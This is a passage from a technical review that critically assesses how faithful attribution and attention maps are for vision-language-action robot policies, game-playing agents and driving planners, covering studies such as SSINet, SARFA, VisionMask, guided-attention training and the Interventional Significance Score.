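The same study used LIBERO-10 to measure where the two policies' attention went. The researchers averaged the attention from all action positions and used outlines from the simulator to find the patches that showed the robot or the objects in the task.

| | OpenVLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest patch is on the robot or a task object | 96% | 63% |
| Share of image attention on the robot and task objects | 59% | 63% |
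| Average success, nothing blocked | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Average success, action-to-image links blocked | 23.4% | 1.0% |

OpenVLA had the higher hit rate, meaning its brightest patch fell on relevant parts of the image more often, but only π₀.₅ failed almost completely without direct access to the image. A high hit rate therefore does not imply strong dependence on the image, though two policies are too few to establish a general relationship.

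One reason is that both attention measures include only attention to the image. If an action position gives 5% of its attention to the image and 95% to the text, the image patch with the most attention can still be on the mug every time. The measures show how the policy divides its attention among patches, not how much the image matters compared with other inputs.

The measures also lack a baseline. Shi, Ren and colleagues measured overlap as the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. They found that the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped more with the robot and objects together than with the objects alone, and concluded that attention goes to the region where they interact. But randomly chosen patches would also overlap more with the larger region. If the objects cover 5% of the image, the expected overlap is about 0.03, and if the robot and objects cover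 30%, it is about 0.08. The measured overlaps for π₀.₅ were higher, at 0.14 and 0.22, so attention probably favours these regions. The difference between the two may still come partly from the robot and objects together covering a larger area.

The researchers also split each run in half and saw attention move from one object to the next. When the task was to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot. They take this as a sign that the policy encodes the order of the steps. But attention that only follows the gripper would move the same way, because the gripper also goes to the stove first.

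### Hiding regions and changing the instruction

To test the highlighted regions directly, Shi, Ren and colleagues hid parts of the image throughout each run, filling them with the background colour, black or a coarse mosaic. The table shows how many percentage points each policy's success rate fell, averaged over the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different method.

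| Hidden region | Fill-in | π₀.₅ | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | Background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| | Black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| | Mosaic | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| Whole robot | Background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| | Black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| | Mosaic | 19 | 67 | 4 |
| Background | Black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| | Mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

These runs had a different baseline from the knockout runs (75% instead of 93.5% for π₀.₅ on LIBERO-10), so the losses in the two tables are not directly comparable.

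OpenVLA's success rate fell almost to zero when the robot was hidden, regardless of what filled the hidden area, but dropped only 14 to 48 points when the target was hidden. The 96% hit rate can't show this difference because it counts the robot and the objects as one region. OpenVLA-OFT is built on the same model, but its success rate fell far less when the robot was hidden. Fine-tuning evidently changed what the policy depends on, so a map validated on one version may not be valid for the next.

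The choice of what replaces a hidden region matters here as much as it did on Atari. Hiding only the gripper lowered π₀.₅'s score by 53 points when the patch was the background colour but by 7 when it was black, so a test using only black would have suggested that the gripper hardly matters. A black patch still marks the gripper's position, so the policy may depend more on where the gripper is than on what it looks like.

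Averages can also hide exceptions. When the target object was painted in the background colour, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in at most 4% of runs on nine of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. On the remaining task it succeeded in every run with all three fill-ins. The robot evidently did not need to see that object, so an attention map that highlighted it would have been misleading.

In the last experiment, the researchers kept the scene and changed the objects named in seven instructions. In three cases success fell sharply to 30%, for example from 90% when "book" became "mug". In the other four cases it changed by between −10 and +25 points. The success rates appear to refer to the original task, so high success after an edit means the robot ignored the new word. A fall shows that the word had some effect, but not that the robot went for the newly named object. The rates are all multiples of 5%, which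 suggests about 20 runs each, so differences of 5 or 10 points mean little.

### The same attention with different behaviour

If attention maps recorded what drives a policy, a change that makes the policy depend more on an object should show up in them. *STAR* provides a test of this. The method changes the last third of a VLA's layers without any retraining. Normally, layer k adds an update Δhₖ to the vectors it receives. STAR replaces the update with a running average

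mₖ = βmₖ₋₁ + (1 − β)Δhₖ

so that some of what earlier layers added carries over into later ones. For π₀.₅, β varies between 0.25 and 0.55 and is higher when the robot is moving steadily.

The researchers hid the target object and measured the relative change in the vectors used to produce the action. At the last layer of π₀.₅, this change was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it. With STAR, gradient maps of the action also shifted towards the target, but the attention maps and the share of attention on the target stayed almost the same.

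Two details make this result less striking. First, STAR also made the policy more sensitive to hiding irrelevant regions of the same area. The ratios reported in the paper imply that this control measure rose 42%, from about 0.031 to 0.044, while sensitivity to hiding the target rose 55%. Most of the increase was therefore general sensitivity to changes in the image. Second, the attention maps had limited room to change. The paper shows maps for layers 13, 16 and 18, and STAR starts at layer 13. That layer computes its attention from vectors that STAR has not yet changed, so its map can differ only through the repeated steps in which π₀.₅ refines an action. Layer 18 computes its attention before the last update that STAR alters.

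The effect on behaviour was also small. On LIBERO-PRO, the average success of π₀.₅ rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. All of the gain came from the set of tasks with changed goals or target objects, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Average success on the other four sets fell from 58.5% to 58.0%. With 500 runs per set, the 12-point rise is too large to be chance, but one or two of the set's ten tasks could account for it. On a real arm, STAR succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and the unmodified policy in 17, which is no evidence of a difference.

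The result still shows that an attention map can miss a change that affects what a robot does. But the change was artificial and made late in the network, so the result doesn't show how often maps would miss the changes that ordinary training produces.

### Attention trained to look right

Some researchers train a policy's attention to match regions that people consider important. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this for CIL++, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator using three cameras. They report that its original maps were unreadable even when it drove perfectly. They made masks M of nearby vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders, and added a penalty for the difference between each mask and the average attention A in the last layer:

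L = L_action + λ Σⱼ Mⱼ log(Mⱼ / Aⱼ)

The sum is the KL divergence, and λ sets its importance. The network needs the masks only in training.

*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) penalises differences between human gaze and a VLA's attention from the instruction to the image. A separate network predicts the gaze from video of the robot. *A³-VLA* (2026) uses a looser penalty. It identifies the target object from patches that start to change when the robot makes contact, and penalises the policy only if less than 25% of the instruction's attention falls on them. A similar rule applies to the robot's own position, and a further loss brings the target object's visual features closer to the instruction.

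| Work and test | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Porres and colleagues, 14 hours of training data | 41% | 79% |
| Porres and colleagues, 55 hours of training data | 70% | 73% |
| Pani and Yang, LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9% | 95.5% |
| *A³-VLA* with π₀, VLABench | 47% | 64% |

The maps also match gaze much more closely. In Pani and Yang's experiments, the share of predicted gaze that fell on the ten brightest patches rose from 19% to 51%. But the penalty trains the policy to produce attention that matches gaze, so a good match shows only that training worked. It doesn't show that the policy uses those regions, because a policy can satisfy a penalty on one layer while other layers pass on information from anywhere in the image.

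The gains in success are evidence that the guidance is useful, but much weaker evidence that the policy now acts on the highlighted regions, because the guidance also supplies new information about which objects matter. The driving results fit this explanation. With only four hours of data, guidance raised success from 16% to 65%, but with 55 hours the gain was about two drives in 60. A network with enough demonstrations may learn which objects matter without guidance. With 55 hours, guidance still raised a score for avoiding infractions from 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 means no infractions.

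In Pani and Yang's controls, training the attention to be uniform reduced success on LIBERO-Spatial to 57.1%, and using a different gaze model gave 86.3%, about the same as no guidance. The choice of target therefore matters, since adding just any penalty does not improve success. When they made the gaze penalty 10,000 times as strong, average success over the four LIBERO suites fell to 41.6%, compared with 82% without guidance and 90.8% with the weaker penalty. The strong penalty presumably gave the closest match to gaze, so the most human-looking maps may have come from the least successful policy.

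In *A³-VLA*, removing the penalty on the instruction's attention lowered success from 64% to 52%, more than removing any other part. This suggests that the penalty accounts for much of the gain, but not that it works by changing attention. To test that, researchers could teach the policy the same regions without the penalty, for example by training an extra output to outline the target. If success rose by as much, the benefit would come from the extra labels rather than from where the policy attends.

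Changing the background gives a check that isn't circular, because a policy that has learned to act on the target should lose little when the surroundings change. With unseen textures, the success rate of π₀.₅ on VLABench fell from 41% to 18%, while that of the version trained with *A³-VLA* fell from 67% to 42%. The guided policy kept a larger share of its success but lost about as many points (25, compared with 23), so its behaviour still depended heavily on how the scene looked.

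Porres and colleagues also tested multiplying the camera image by a predicted mask, which removes everything outside the chosen objects before the driving network receives the image. After training on 14 hours of data, this network completed 66% of its drives, compared with 79% with guided attention and 41% without guidance. Unlike guided attention, the mask guarantees that a billboard outside it can affect the steering only through the network that predicts the mask.

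## Studies that apply one method in several environments

The most direct way to test whether explanations transfer is to apply the same attribution method to different agents in different environments. Few researchers have done this. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual practice as drawing attribution maps for one agent in a few situations and inspecting them by eye.

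### A learned mask on Atari and in Duckietown

In 2020, Shi and colleagues introduced the learned-mask method SSINet (self-supervised interpretable network) and tested it on Atari games and the Duckietown driving simulator. They first trained an agent and recorded 50,000 of its observations and actions. They then trained the mask network with the two-part loss described earlier, which penalises changes in the action and, with weight α, the size of the mask. This network reuses the agent's image encoder, so only the part that turns the encoder's output into a mask is new.

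The mask multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, so a fully removed pixel turns black. This caused a problem in Tennis, where a relevant feature is already black. A black pixel has the value 0 and stays at 0 whatever the mask value. Keeping it can't reduce the first part of the loss but does add to the second, so the mask removes it however much the agent relies on it. Shi and colleagues solved this by adding a small value to every pixel.

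The same problem could arise on a road at night, where tyres and unlit vehicles are close to black, and a tester may not know in advance which dark features matter. Adding a small value to every pixel would help only a little. If the value is 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, removing a black feature changes its pixels by 10, compared with about 255 for a white lane line.

To compare SSINet with older methods, Shi and colleagues trained new agents that saw only the pixels kept by each method's masks. The table shows the average return, or total reward, over five training runs:

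| Game | SSINet | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

The methods rank in the same order in all three games, and SSINet leads blur maps by 29% to 58%. However, SSINet trains its masks for this use, whereas the other two methods produce scores that must be converted into masks. The comparison also omits how many pixels each mask kept, so some agents may have scored higher because they saw more of the screen.

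The shape of the masks could also leak information. SSINet draws each mask from the whole frame, using the encoder of an agent that already plays well. If the mask were wider whenever that agent would move left, a new agent could learn to move left from the width alone. Shi and colleagues ran this comparison only on Atari, so it provides no evidence that SSINet beats blur or gradient maps on driving.

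### Masked agents that drive better

In Duckietown, Shi and colleagues trained the agent on one simple loop of road and tested it on ten maps, which combined five routes with two backgrounds, one mostly grass and the other a city with buildings and vehicles. The agent's average reward over 15 runs per map was higher with masked images than with complete ones on every map except an S-shaped route through the city. They conclude that the masks keep the information the task needs and filter out the rest.

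This is good evidence that the kept pixels are enough to drive with, but weaker evidence that the masks explain the original agent, because an agent that behaved identically would earn the same return. For example, a building might make the original agent drift left. If the mask hides the building, the masked agent stays in its lane and earns more, but the mask marks the building as unimportant even though it caused the drift. Shi and colleagues do show sequences where both agents choose almost the same actions. To check the masks on the other maps, they would need to compare the two agents' steering on the same frames, particularly where the original drives badly.

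Shi and colleagues also used the masks to explain failures. On two of the city routes, the car reached a left turn surrounded by grass and a lake, unlike anything on the training road. The highlighting moved from the white edge line to the grass and the lake, and the car got stuck. They call this change in highlighting "attention shift" and regard it as the cause of the failure.

Their evidence is a sequence of images, which fits at least two other explanations. The car may have turned the wrong way first, leaving little but grass and water in view to highlight. Or the mask network, which was presumably trained only on the training road, may have produced poor masks in an unfamiliar place while the agent failed for some other reason. An occlusion map would help rule out a faulty mask network because it needs no training. Removing the lake from the simulator and repeating the turn would test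 whether the lake caused the failure.

Shi and colleagues then looked for a relationship between mask quality and return. They trained several masks for the same agent with different values of α and compared them with the right edge line and the dashed centre line, which they had marked by hand. They measured mask quality on ten images from the training road and return on four maps. R² is the share of the variation in return that a straight-line fit accounts for.

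| Measure of mask quality | R² across the four maps |
|---|---|
| Share of the lines kept | 0.27–0.55 |
| Share of the background removed | 0.01–0.09 |
| Product of these two shares | 0.50–0.76 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.56–0.81 |
| F1 score | 0.02–0.16 |

The paper emphasises the product and the AUC, but the F1 score, which is also a combined measure, barely correlates with return. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the lines kept and the share of the mask that lies on the lines. Suppose the lines cover 5% of the image. A mask that keeps all of the lines and 10% of the background has a product of 0.90 and an F1 score of 0.51, while one that keeps half of the lines and 1% of the background has a product of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.59. The two measures rank these masks in opposite orders, so the reported relationship with return depends on how heavily a measure penalises background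 kept in the mask.

The correlation is also between return and what people expect a driver to use. All the masks belong to one agent, which stays the same when α changes. The correlation therefore shows that this agent drives better when it can see the lane lines and little else, but not which mask best describes what the agent normally relies on.

### SARFA in chess, Go and Atari

Puri and colleagues drew SARFA saliency maps for chess, Go, and the Atari games Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. They report quantitative results only for chess. For Go and Atari, they show examples in which SARFA highlights fewer irrelevant regions than earlier saliency methods.

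In one experiment, 40 skilled chess players each tried to solve 15 puzzles, either without a saliency map or with a map from one of three methods. One method, an earlier rule by Iyer and colleagues, scores a piece by how much removing it lowers the Q-value of the chosen move.

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' rule | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
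| Iyer and colleagues' rule | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

According to the paper's text, the maps from Iyer and colleagues' rule are slightly better than no map, but in the table they are much worse, so either the text or the table must be wrong. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between SARFA and no map.

Each puzzle has one correct move, so a map that explains that move also works as a hint. The result shows that SARFA's hints helped players, but they could have helped even if the chess program had found the move in some other way. The benefit also did not carry over to Ms. Pac-Man, where people who used SARFA maps to identify agents' goals did no better than guessing.

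In another test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores had an AUC of 0.92, so a marked piece scored higher than an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The AUC stayed at 0.92 when Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts, or SARFA, considered irrelevant. Huber and colleagues point out that this is a test of plausibility.

The chess results are also hard to extend to images because SARFA alters chess positions and images differently. Puri and colleagues remove a chess piece and leave a legal position, which is a scene intervention, but on Atari they blur part of the frame. SARFA's best evidence therefore comes from chess, where the fill-in problem hardly arises.

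Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing things can't show the importance of an empty square. This limitation could matter a lot for a car, which may change lanes because of a gap in the traffic. Blurring the empty road in the gap might change very little, so a tester would have to add a vehicle there to find out whether the gap mattered.

### VisionMask in games and on a simulated highway

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) applies the same quantitative tests to games and driving. It tests its own method, VisionMask, and five others on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, the 3D shooting game VizDoom, and Highway-env, a simple driving simulator.

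VisionMask trains a network to draw one mask for each available action. One term of the loss is low when the mask for the chosen action leads the agent to choose that action and the masks for other actions don't. Another term is lowest when the agent sees only what the mask leaves out and favors no action over the others. This helps with redundant evidence such as two lane lines, because the loss stays high until the mask includes both. A final term limits the size of the mask.

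The table shows how often the agent chose the same action after the low-scoring parts of the image were filled in. Explainer is a learned-mask method for image classifiers.

| Method | Mario | Enduro | Seaquest | Ms. Pac-Man | VizDoom | Highway-env |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 98.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| Explainer | 92.2% | 90.2% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 95.0% |
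| RISE | 80.5% | 90.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| LIME | 78.7% | 88.1% | 90.1% | 84.5% | 72.1% | 77.8% |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 27.9% | 44.8% | 42.4% | 76.1% | 97.6% |
| Blur method | 16.9% | 27.4% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 75.2% | 92.7% |

VisionMask came first in every environment on this measure and on insertion, and lost only one deletion test, to RISE on Mario. The order of the other methods varied widely between environments. SARFA and the blur method were the two worst on Mario and the Atari games, but SARFA was second and the blur method fourth on Highway-env. For the five methods other than VisionMask, the rank correlation between Seaquest and Highway-env is −0.1 for the measure in the table and −0.6 for insertion, so the Seaquest results would not have helped someone choose among those five for driving.

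Driving itself may not have caused the change. Zuo and colleagues used PPO agents, which output action probabilities, for Mario and the Atari games, but DQN agents, which output Q-values, for VizDoom and Highway-env. The ranking had already begun to change on VizDoom, which is a game. Applying softmax to similar Q-values gives almost equal probabilities. Highway-env has five actions, so equal probabilities would be 20% each, and the deletion scores of all six methods lie between 19.8% and 20.9%. The insertion scores range only from 22.1% to 25.8%. Scores this close make it hard to tell good maps from bad ones.

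The percentages on Highway-env may also be high partly because the agent often chooses the same action. If the agent speeds up in most test frames and also on an empty road, a map that hides every vehicle will still score well. Comparing against a completely filled-in image would have shown how much of the 98% comes from the map.

VisionMask has an advantage in these tests because its training uses the same fill-in and a very similar goal. Zuo and colleagues chose the fill-in separately for each environment, using the sea and the oxygen bar's background in Seaquest, for example, and plain grey on Highway-env. A real street has no single background colour to choose. In a further experiment on Mario, changing the fill-in from the background colour to black lowered VisionMask's insertion score from 67.5% to 51.7%, although it improved the deletion score from 20.4% to 16.8%.

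Highway-env also lacks most of the difficulties described earlier. Its agent sees four small greyscale frames and picks one of five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, so the task is closer to playing an Atari game than to driving a car with several cameras and continuous steering.

Zuo and colleagues ran their other tests only on games. They removed highlighted objects from selected images of Mario, Enduro and Seaquest and found that the agent's action changed. They also showed 63 people nine maps from these games, and over 89% of the answers described the maps as helpful. These answers are weak evidence, because participants' ratings in the Ms. Pac-Man study did not match their accuracy.

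### Moving the Atari blur method to robot arms

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) applied the blur method developed for Atari to two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco. Each arm had to reach a randomly placed target.

The formula needed almost no change because the researchers had divided each direction of movement into five fixed steps. The policy output one logit per step, 15 in total for Fetch and 30 for Jaco, so the score could be computed from the change in all of them, as on Atari. The formula would have been harder to apply to an arm with continuous outputs.

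The blurred fill-in did not transfer. Some agents appeared to mistake the blurred patch for the target, so the map marked places where the method had in effect added a target. Dai and colleagues replaced the blur with an average of many frames. Because the target's position varies, it mostly disappears from the average, leaving roughly what the camera would see without it. The new maps had fewer artefacts, and Integrated Gradients also improved when they used the average image as its baseline instead of black.

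This is a useful warning, because Greydanus and colleagues had chosen blur for Atari on the grounds that it adds nothing new to the frame. The replacement, an average image, makes sense for a fixed camera above a table, but averaging the views from a moving car would give a smear of road and sky that matches no particular place.

Dai and colleagues judged by eye which maps were best and warn that such judgments may not agree with quantitative measures. Their experiment is good evidence that blur can fail on a robot arm, but it doesn't establish that maps made with the average image are faithful.

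### Maps used to train agents

In *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) use attribution maps during training in several environments. They penalise any difference between the network's Q-value for the complete image and its Q-value for an image that keeps only the highest-scoring pixels. They also train the network to predict its own attribution map from an image with altered colours and background.

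The experiments covered five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, and one robotic task. When natural videos replaced the background, the ground and the shadows, the method's average return on the five control tasks was 748, compared with 468 for the next best method. In a separate comparison, the agent's return was about 370 with either of the two additions alone and 126 with neither.

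In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025) extend the penalty to altered images and also penalise changes in the agent's actions. They report average gains over earlier methods of 14% on simulated control tasks, 39% on robot manipulation and 69% on driving in CARLA.

These results show the training methods are useful in different environments, but they are only indirect evidence of the maps' accuracy. The penalty teaches the agent to depend on whatever the map highlights, so a map that was wrong at first can become more accurate because the agent changes to fit it. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the first maps being reasonably good. Repeating the training with random masks of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the maps.

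The choice of map has an even weaker basis. Both groups use guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test on image classifiers. Bertoin and colleagues support their choice by citing Rosynski and colleagues for good results across a range of environments, but Rosynski and colleagues tested only two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, and judged the maps by eye.

Even between Breakout and Seaquest, the methods performed inconsistently. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps overall but only weakly highlighted the paddle in Breakout. Grad-CAM showed the paddle better, but in Seaquest it missed both the oxygen bar and the rescued divers. Missing the oxygen bar would be a serious problem when explaining why the submarine surfaces.

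### Tests repeated across environments

Several other methods have been tested only on Atari games, although their papers mention vehicles or robots. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds separate attention masks for the action and the state value, and leaves robot control and driving to future work. *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the SSINet approach to sequences of actions. Its formulas cover continuous actions, but its experiments use only Atari.

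Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, cite driving as a motivation and test their attention mask on 57 Atari games. When a network's image filters overlap, enlarging a coarse map to full size puts the highlighting slightly in the wrong place, a problem that also affects camera images. For filters 8 pixels wide, placed 4 pixels apart on an 84-pixel image, their formula gives an error of up to about 4 pixels, which could be enough to move the highlighting off a small ball. They avoid the error by using non-overlapping filters before the attention step.

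The table shows where researchers ran each test:

| Test | Games | Driving | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with masked images (Shi and colleagues) | Atari | Duckietown | No |
| Retraining on masked images (Shi and colleagues) | Three Atari games | No | No |
| Match with hand-marked lane lines (Shi and colleagues) | No | Duckietown | No |
| Puzzle solving and expert-marked pieces (Puri and colleagues) | Chess | No | No |
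| Same action on masked images, insertion and deletion (Zuo and colleagues) | Five games | Highway-env | No |
| Object removal and user study (Zuo and colleagues) | Mario, Enduro, Seaquest | No | No |
| Inspection by eye (Rosynski and colleagues) | Breakout, Seaquest | No | No |
| Inspection by eye (Dai and colleagues) | No | No | Fetch, Jaco |
| Return after training with maps (Sun and colleagues) | No | CARLA | Yes |

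Only two rows cover both games and driving, and both use small simulated images. Of the two, only the Duckietown test involves continuous steering. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that runs the same faithfulness test on both a game-playing agent and a robot arm.

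## Whether attribution predicts failure in new scenes

Someone deploying a robot usually cares more about where it will fail next than why it made its last movement. Attribution maps might help predict these failures. If a policy's movements depend heavily on wall colour, it will probably struggle in a room with walls of a different colour. A score has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that researchers measure separately, such as the share of tasks a robot fails.

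Predictive validity and faithfulness are different properties, and one can be present without the other. A car's speed may predict the size of the error in its planned path without explaining the plan. A perfectly faithful map may also give no sign of a coming failure, such as when a robot attends to the right mug but its gripper slips.

Research on games has hardly tested whether attribution predicts failure in new scenes. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists only two earlier studies that measured game agents' maps systematically. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) tracked how a Breakout agent's attention to objects developed. Guo and colleagues (2021) found that Atari agents' maps grew more like human gaze as the agents improved. Both studies follow agents through training, when any two measures that increase will correlate even if neither helps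 to predict failure. The evidence on prediction comes from driving and robot arms.

### Which tasks a robot will fail

Zhang and colleagues compute their Interventional Significance Score (ISS) as follows:

1. The policy predicts an action from the complete images of three cameras.
2. A random 7-by-7 grid, enlarged to the size of the image, decides which parts stay sharp and which parts a blurred copy replaces.
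3. The policy predicts again, and every hidden region gets the squared distance between the two actions added to its total.
4. After 100 such masks, the program divides each total by the number of masks expected to hide a region.

With N masks Mₖ that keep each grid cell with probability p, the score of region i is

S(i) = (1 / N(1 − p)) Σₖ (1 − Mₖ(i)) · ‖π(Iₖ) − π(I)‖²

where π(I) is the action for the complete images and π(Iₖ) the action under mask k. To save time, the program computes maps only for some frames and interpolates between them.

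Anyone reimplementing the score has to decide what p means. In the formula, p = 0.3 is the chance of keeping a cell, so 70% of the image is blurred, but the paper's table of settings lists p as the mask ratio, which suggests that 30% is blurred. The choice changes the scores of unimportant regions, which aren't zero. Suppose only a mug affects the action, and hiding it causes a squared change of 1. The mug scores 1. A patch of wall scores the share of the masks hiding it that also hide the mug, which is 0.7 under the first reading and 0.3 under the second.

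The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) reduces a map to one number. The simulator labels the robot and the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and everything else counts as nuisance. The NMR at 10% is the share of the map's highest-scoring 10% that lies in the nuisance region. An appendix also defines the ratio as the nuisance region's share of the total score, but with a background level of 0.7, that version would mostly measure the size of the nuisance region.

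Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those tasks and 23 unseen ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. The model succeeded in 59% of trials on the trained tasks and 24% on the unseen ones. The NMR at 10% correlated with success at −0.77. This was the strongest correlation among five cut-offs between 1% and 20%, but the researchers describe the others as only slightly weaker, so picking the strongest probably inflates the result only a little.

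The correlation uses 205 points, one for each pair of task and seed. Success on a given task hardly varied between seeds, so it is safer to count only 41 points, one per task, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.87 to −0.61.

Part of the relationship could come from the mix of trained and unseen tasks. Fine-tuning may both raise success and lower the NMR, in which case the ratio might just reflect which tasks the model was trained on. In the paper's per-task results, whether π₀.₅ had trained on a task has a correlation of about 0.49 with success. The NMR's correlation with success is considerably stronger, so it must carry some further information about which tasks are hard.

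The NMR could predict failure without measuring what the policy relies on. Tasks with small objects leave more of the image in the nuisance region, and small objects are also harder to grasp, so the NMR would predict failure even if the maps were random. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the size of the nuisance region alone predicts success, or how well the same ratio works with attention maps. It is also unclear whether the maps behind this correlation came from recorded demonstrations or from the robot's own attempts. If they came from its attempts, a high NMR could be a result of failing, because a robot that has already knocked over the cup sees unusual images.

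### Whether the fidelity test favours the score

To test fidelity, Zhang and colleagues altered only the nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes by adding texture, warping the image or blurring random patches. They then measured how closely the change in each map correlated with the change in the action. In the three settings, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS; 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention; and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for a third method, which scores each patch by the length of its vector.

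This test favours ISS over attention maps, because the action for the complete image appears in both quantities being compared. For example, suppose the action is a single number, and it is 0 for the complete image, 2 with the mug hidden and 1 with the table edge hidden. The scores are the squared differences from the complete image's action, so they are 4 for the mug and 1 for the table edge. If new texture on the wall changes the action for the complete image to 1 and leaves the other two the same, the scores become 1 and 0. The ISS map therefore changes whenever these differences change, even if the actions for the hidden versions stay the same. An attention map is not calculated from the action, so it doesn't have this advantage.

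Two other choices also favor ISS. The same masking procedure produces both the blurred patches and the score. The attention maps come from the last layer of the image encoder, before the policy combines the image with the instruction, so they can't reflect which object the robot should pick up. Attention from the part of the network that produces the action would have been a stronger baseline.

A fairer test would use only the map of the unaltered image. Altering the nuisance region should change the action a lot if the region's score on that map is high, and very little if it is low. This would be a prediction because the researchers would have the score before they altered the image.

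Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the nuisance regions to check how stable the maps were, using the 200 episodes in which the noise changed the action least. The vector-length maps were the most stable, with an average similarity of 0.999, followed by ISS at 0.995 and attention at 0.959. But the vector-length maps also had the lowest fidelity, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method.

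### Camera views and cost

The NMR differed a lot between cameras. The table shows its value at 10% for one moment in a task where the robot closes a jar:

| Change to the image | Wrist camera | Front camera | Overhead camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Texture | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Warping | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Blurred patches | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

The wrist camera may have lower values simply because the gripper and jar fill most of its view. To compare cameras fairly, a tester would have to divide each value by the share of that camera's view that counts as nuisance. If the model relies mainly on the background in the front view, an average over all three cameras could also hide it.

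One map takes 5.18 seconds to compute, while π₀.₅ produces new movements every 0.4 seconds, so the score is suitable for checking recordings but too slow for stopping a moving robot. The researchers picked 100 masks and p = 0.3 because masking changed the action least with those settings. This criterion favors masks that hide little and does not test whether the map is right.

All these results come from one policy in one simulator. The score also relies on the policy having one dominant option at each moment, so it can miss an obstacle that the car could pass on either side, as in the earlier example.

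### Which road scenes a planner will get wrong

Yang and colleagues asked a similar question about three driving planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which each turn six camera images into a planned path. They divided all six images into small patches that follow colour boundaries, and looked for the patches that best explain the path. For a set of patches A, their objective adds two scores with adjustable weights:

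- Sufficiency is minus the distance between the original path and the path planned from A alone.
- Necessity is the distance between the original path and the path planned with A removed.

Using both scores accounts for redundancy, which simple occlusion misses. Suppose either of two lane lines is enough to keep the path in place, removing both shifts it by 1, and the weights are equal. Adding the first line to an empty set raises sufficiency from −1 to 0, and adding the second raises necessity from 0 to 1. Both lines therefore score 1, whereas hiding them one at a time would give both zero.

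Trying every patch at every step would take too long, so the researchers group neighbouring patches and rank the groups by how much each one adds to the objective. They then rank the patches inside each group while keeping the higher-ranked groups selected. A patch's score is the amount it adds. With this shortcut, an important patch in a low-ranked group can't rank above any patch in a higher-ranked group.

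They compared this search with RISE and with EAGLE, which searches individual patches without the grouping, on 1,000 recorded moments:

| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| | Grouped search | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
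| | Grouped search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
| | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| | Grouped search | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |
| | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |

The grouped search beats RISE everywhere and comes close to EAGLE in most cases, although its insertion score on UniAD is nearer to RISE's. These tests favour both searches, because both optimise for nearly what the tests measure, which is keeping the path unchanged with few patches. Even the fastest search takes about three minutes for one moment of driving.

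### Three statistics from six cameras

Yang and colleagues then reduced each set of six maps to three numbers. The first, entropy (−Σ p log p over all pixels), is low when a few pixels hold most of the attribution. The second is the spatial variance of the attribution within each camera. The third is a Gini coefficient, which is high when one or two cameras hold most of the total attribution. The researchers expected concentrated attribution to signal risk, because a planner that depends on one small region is vulnerable to disturbances there.

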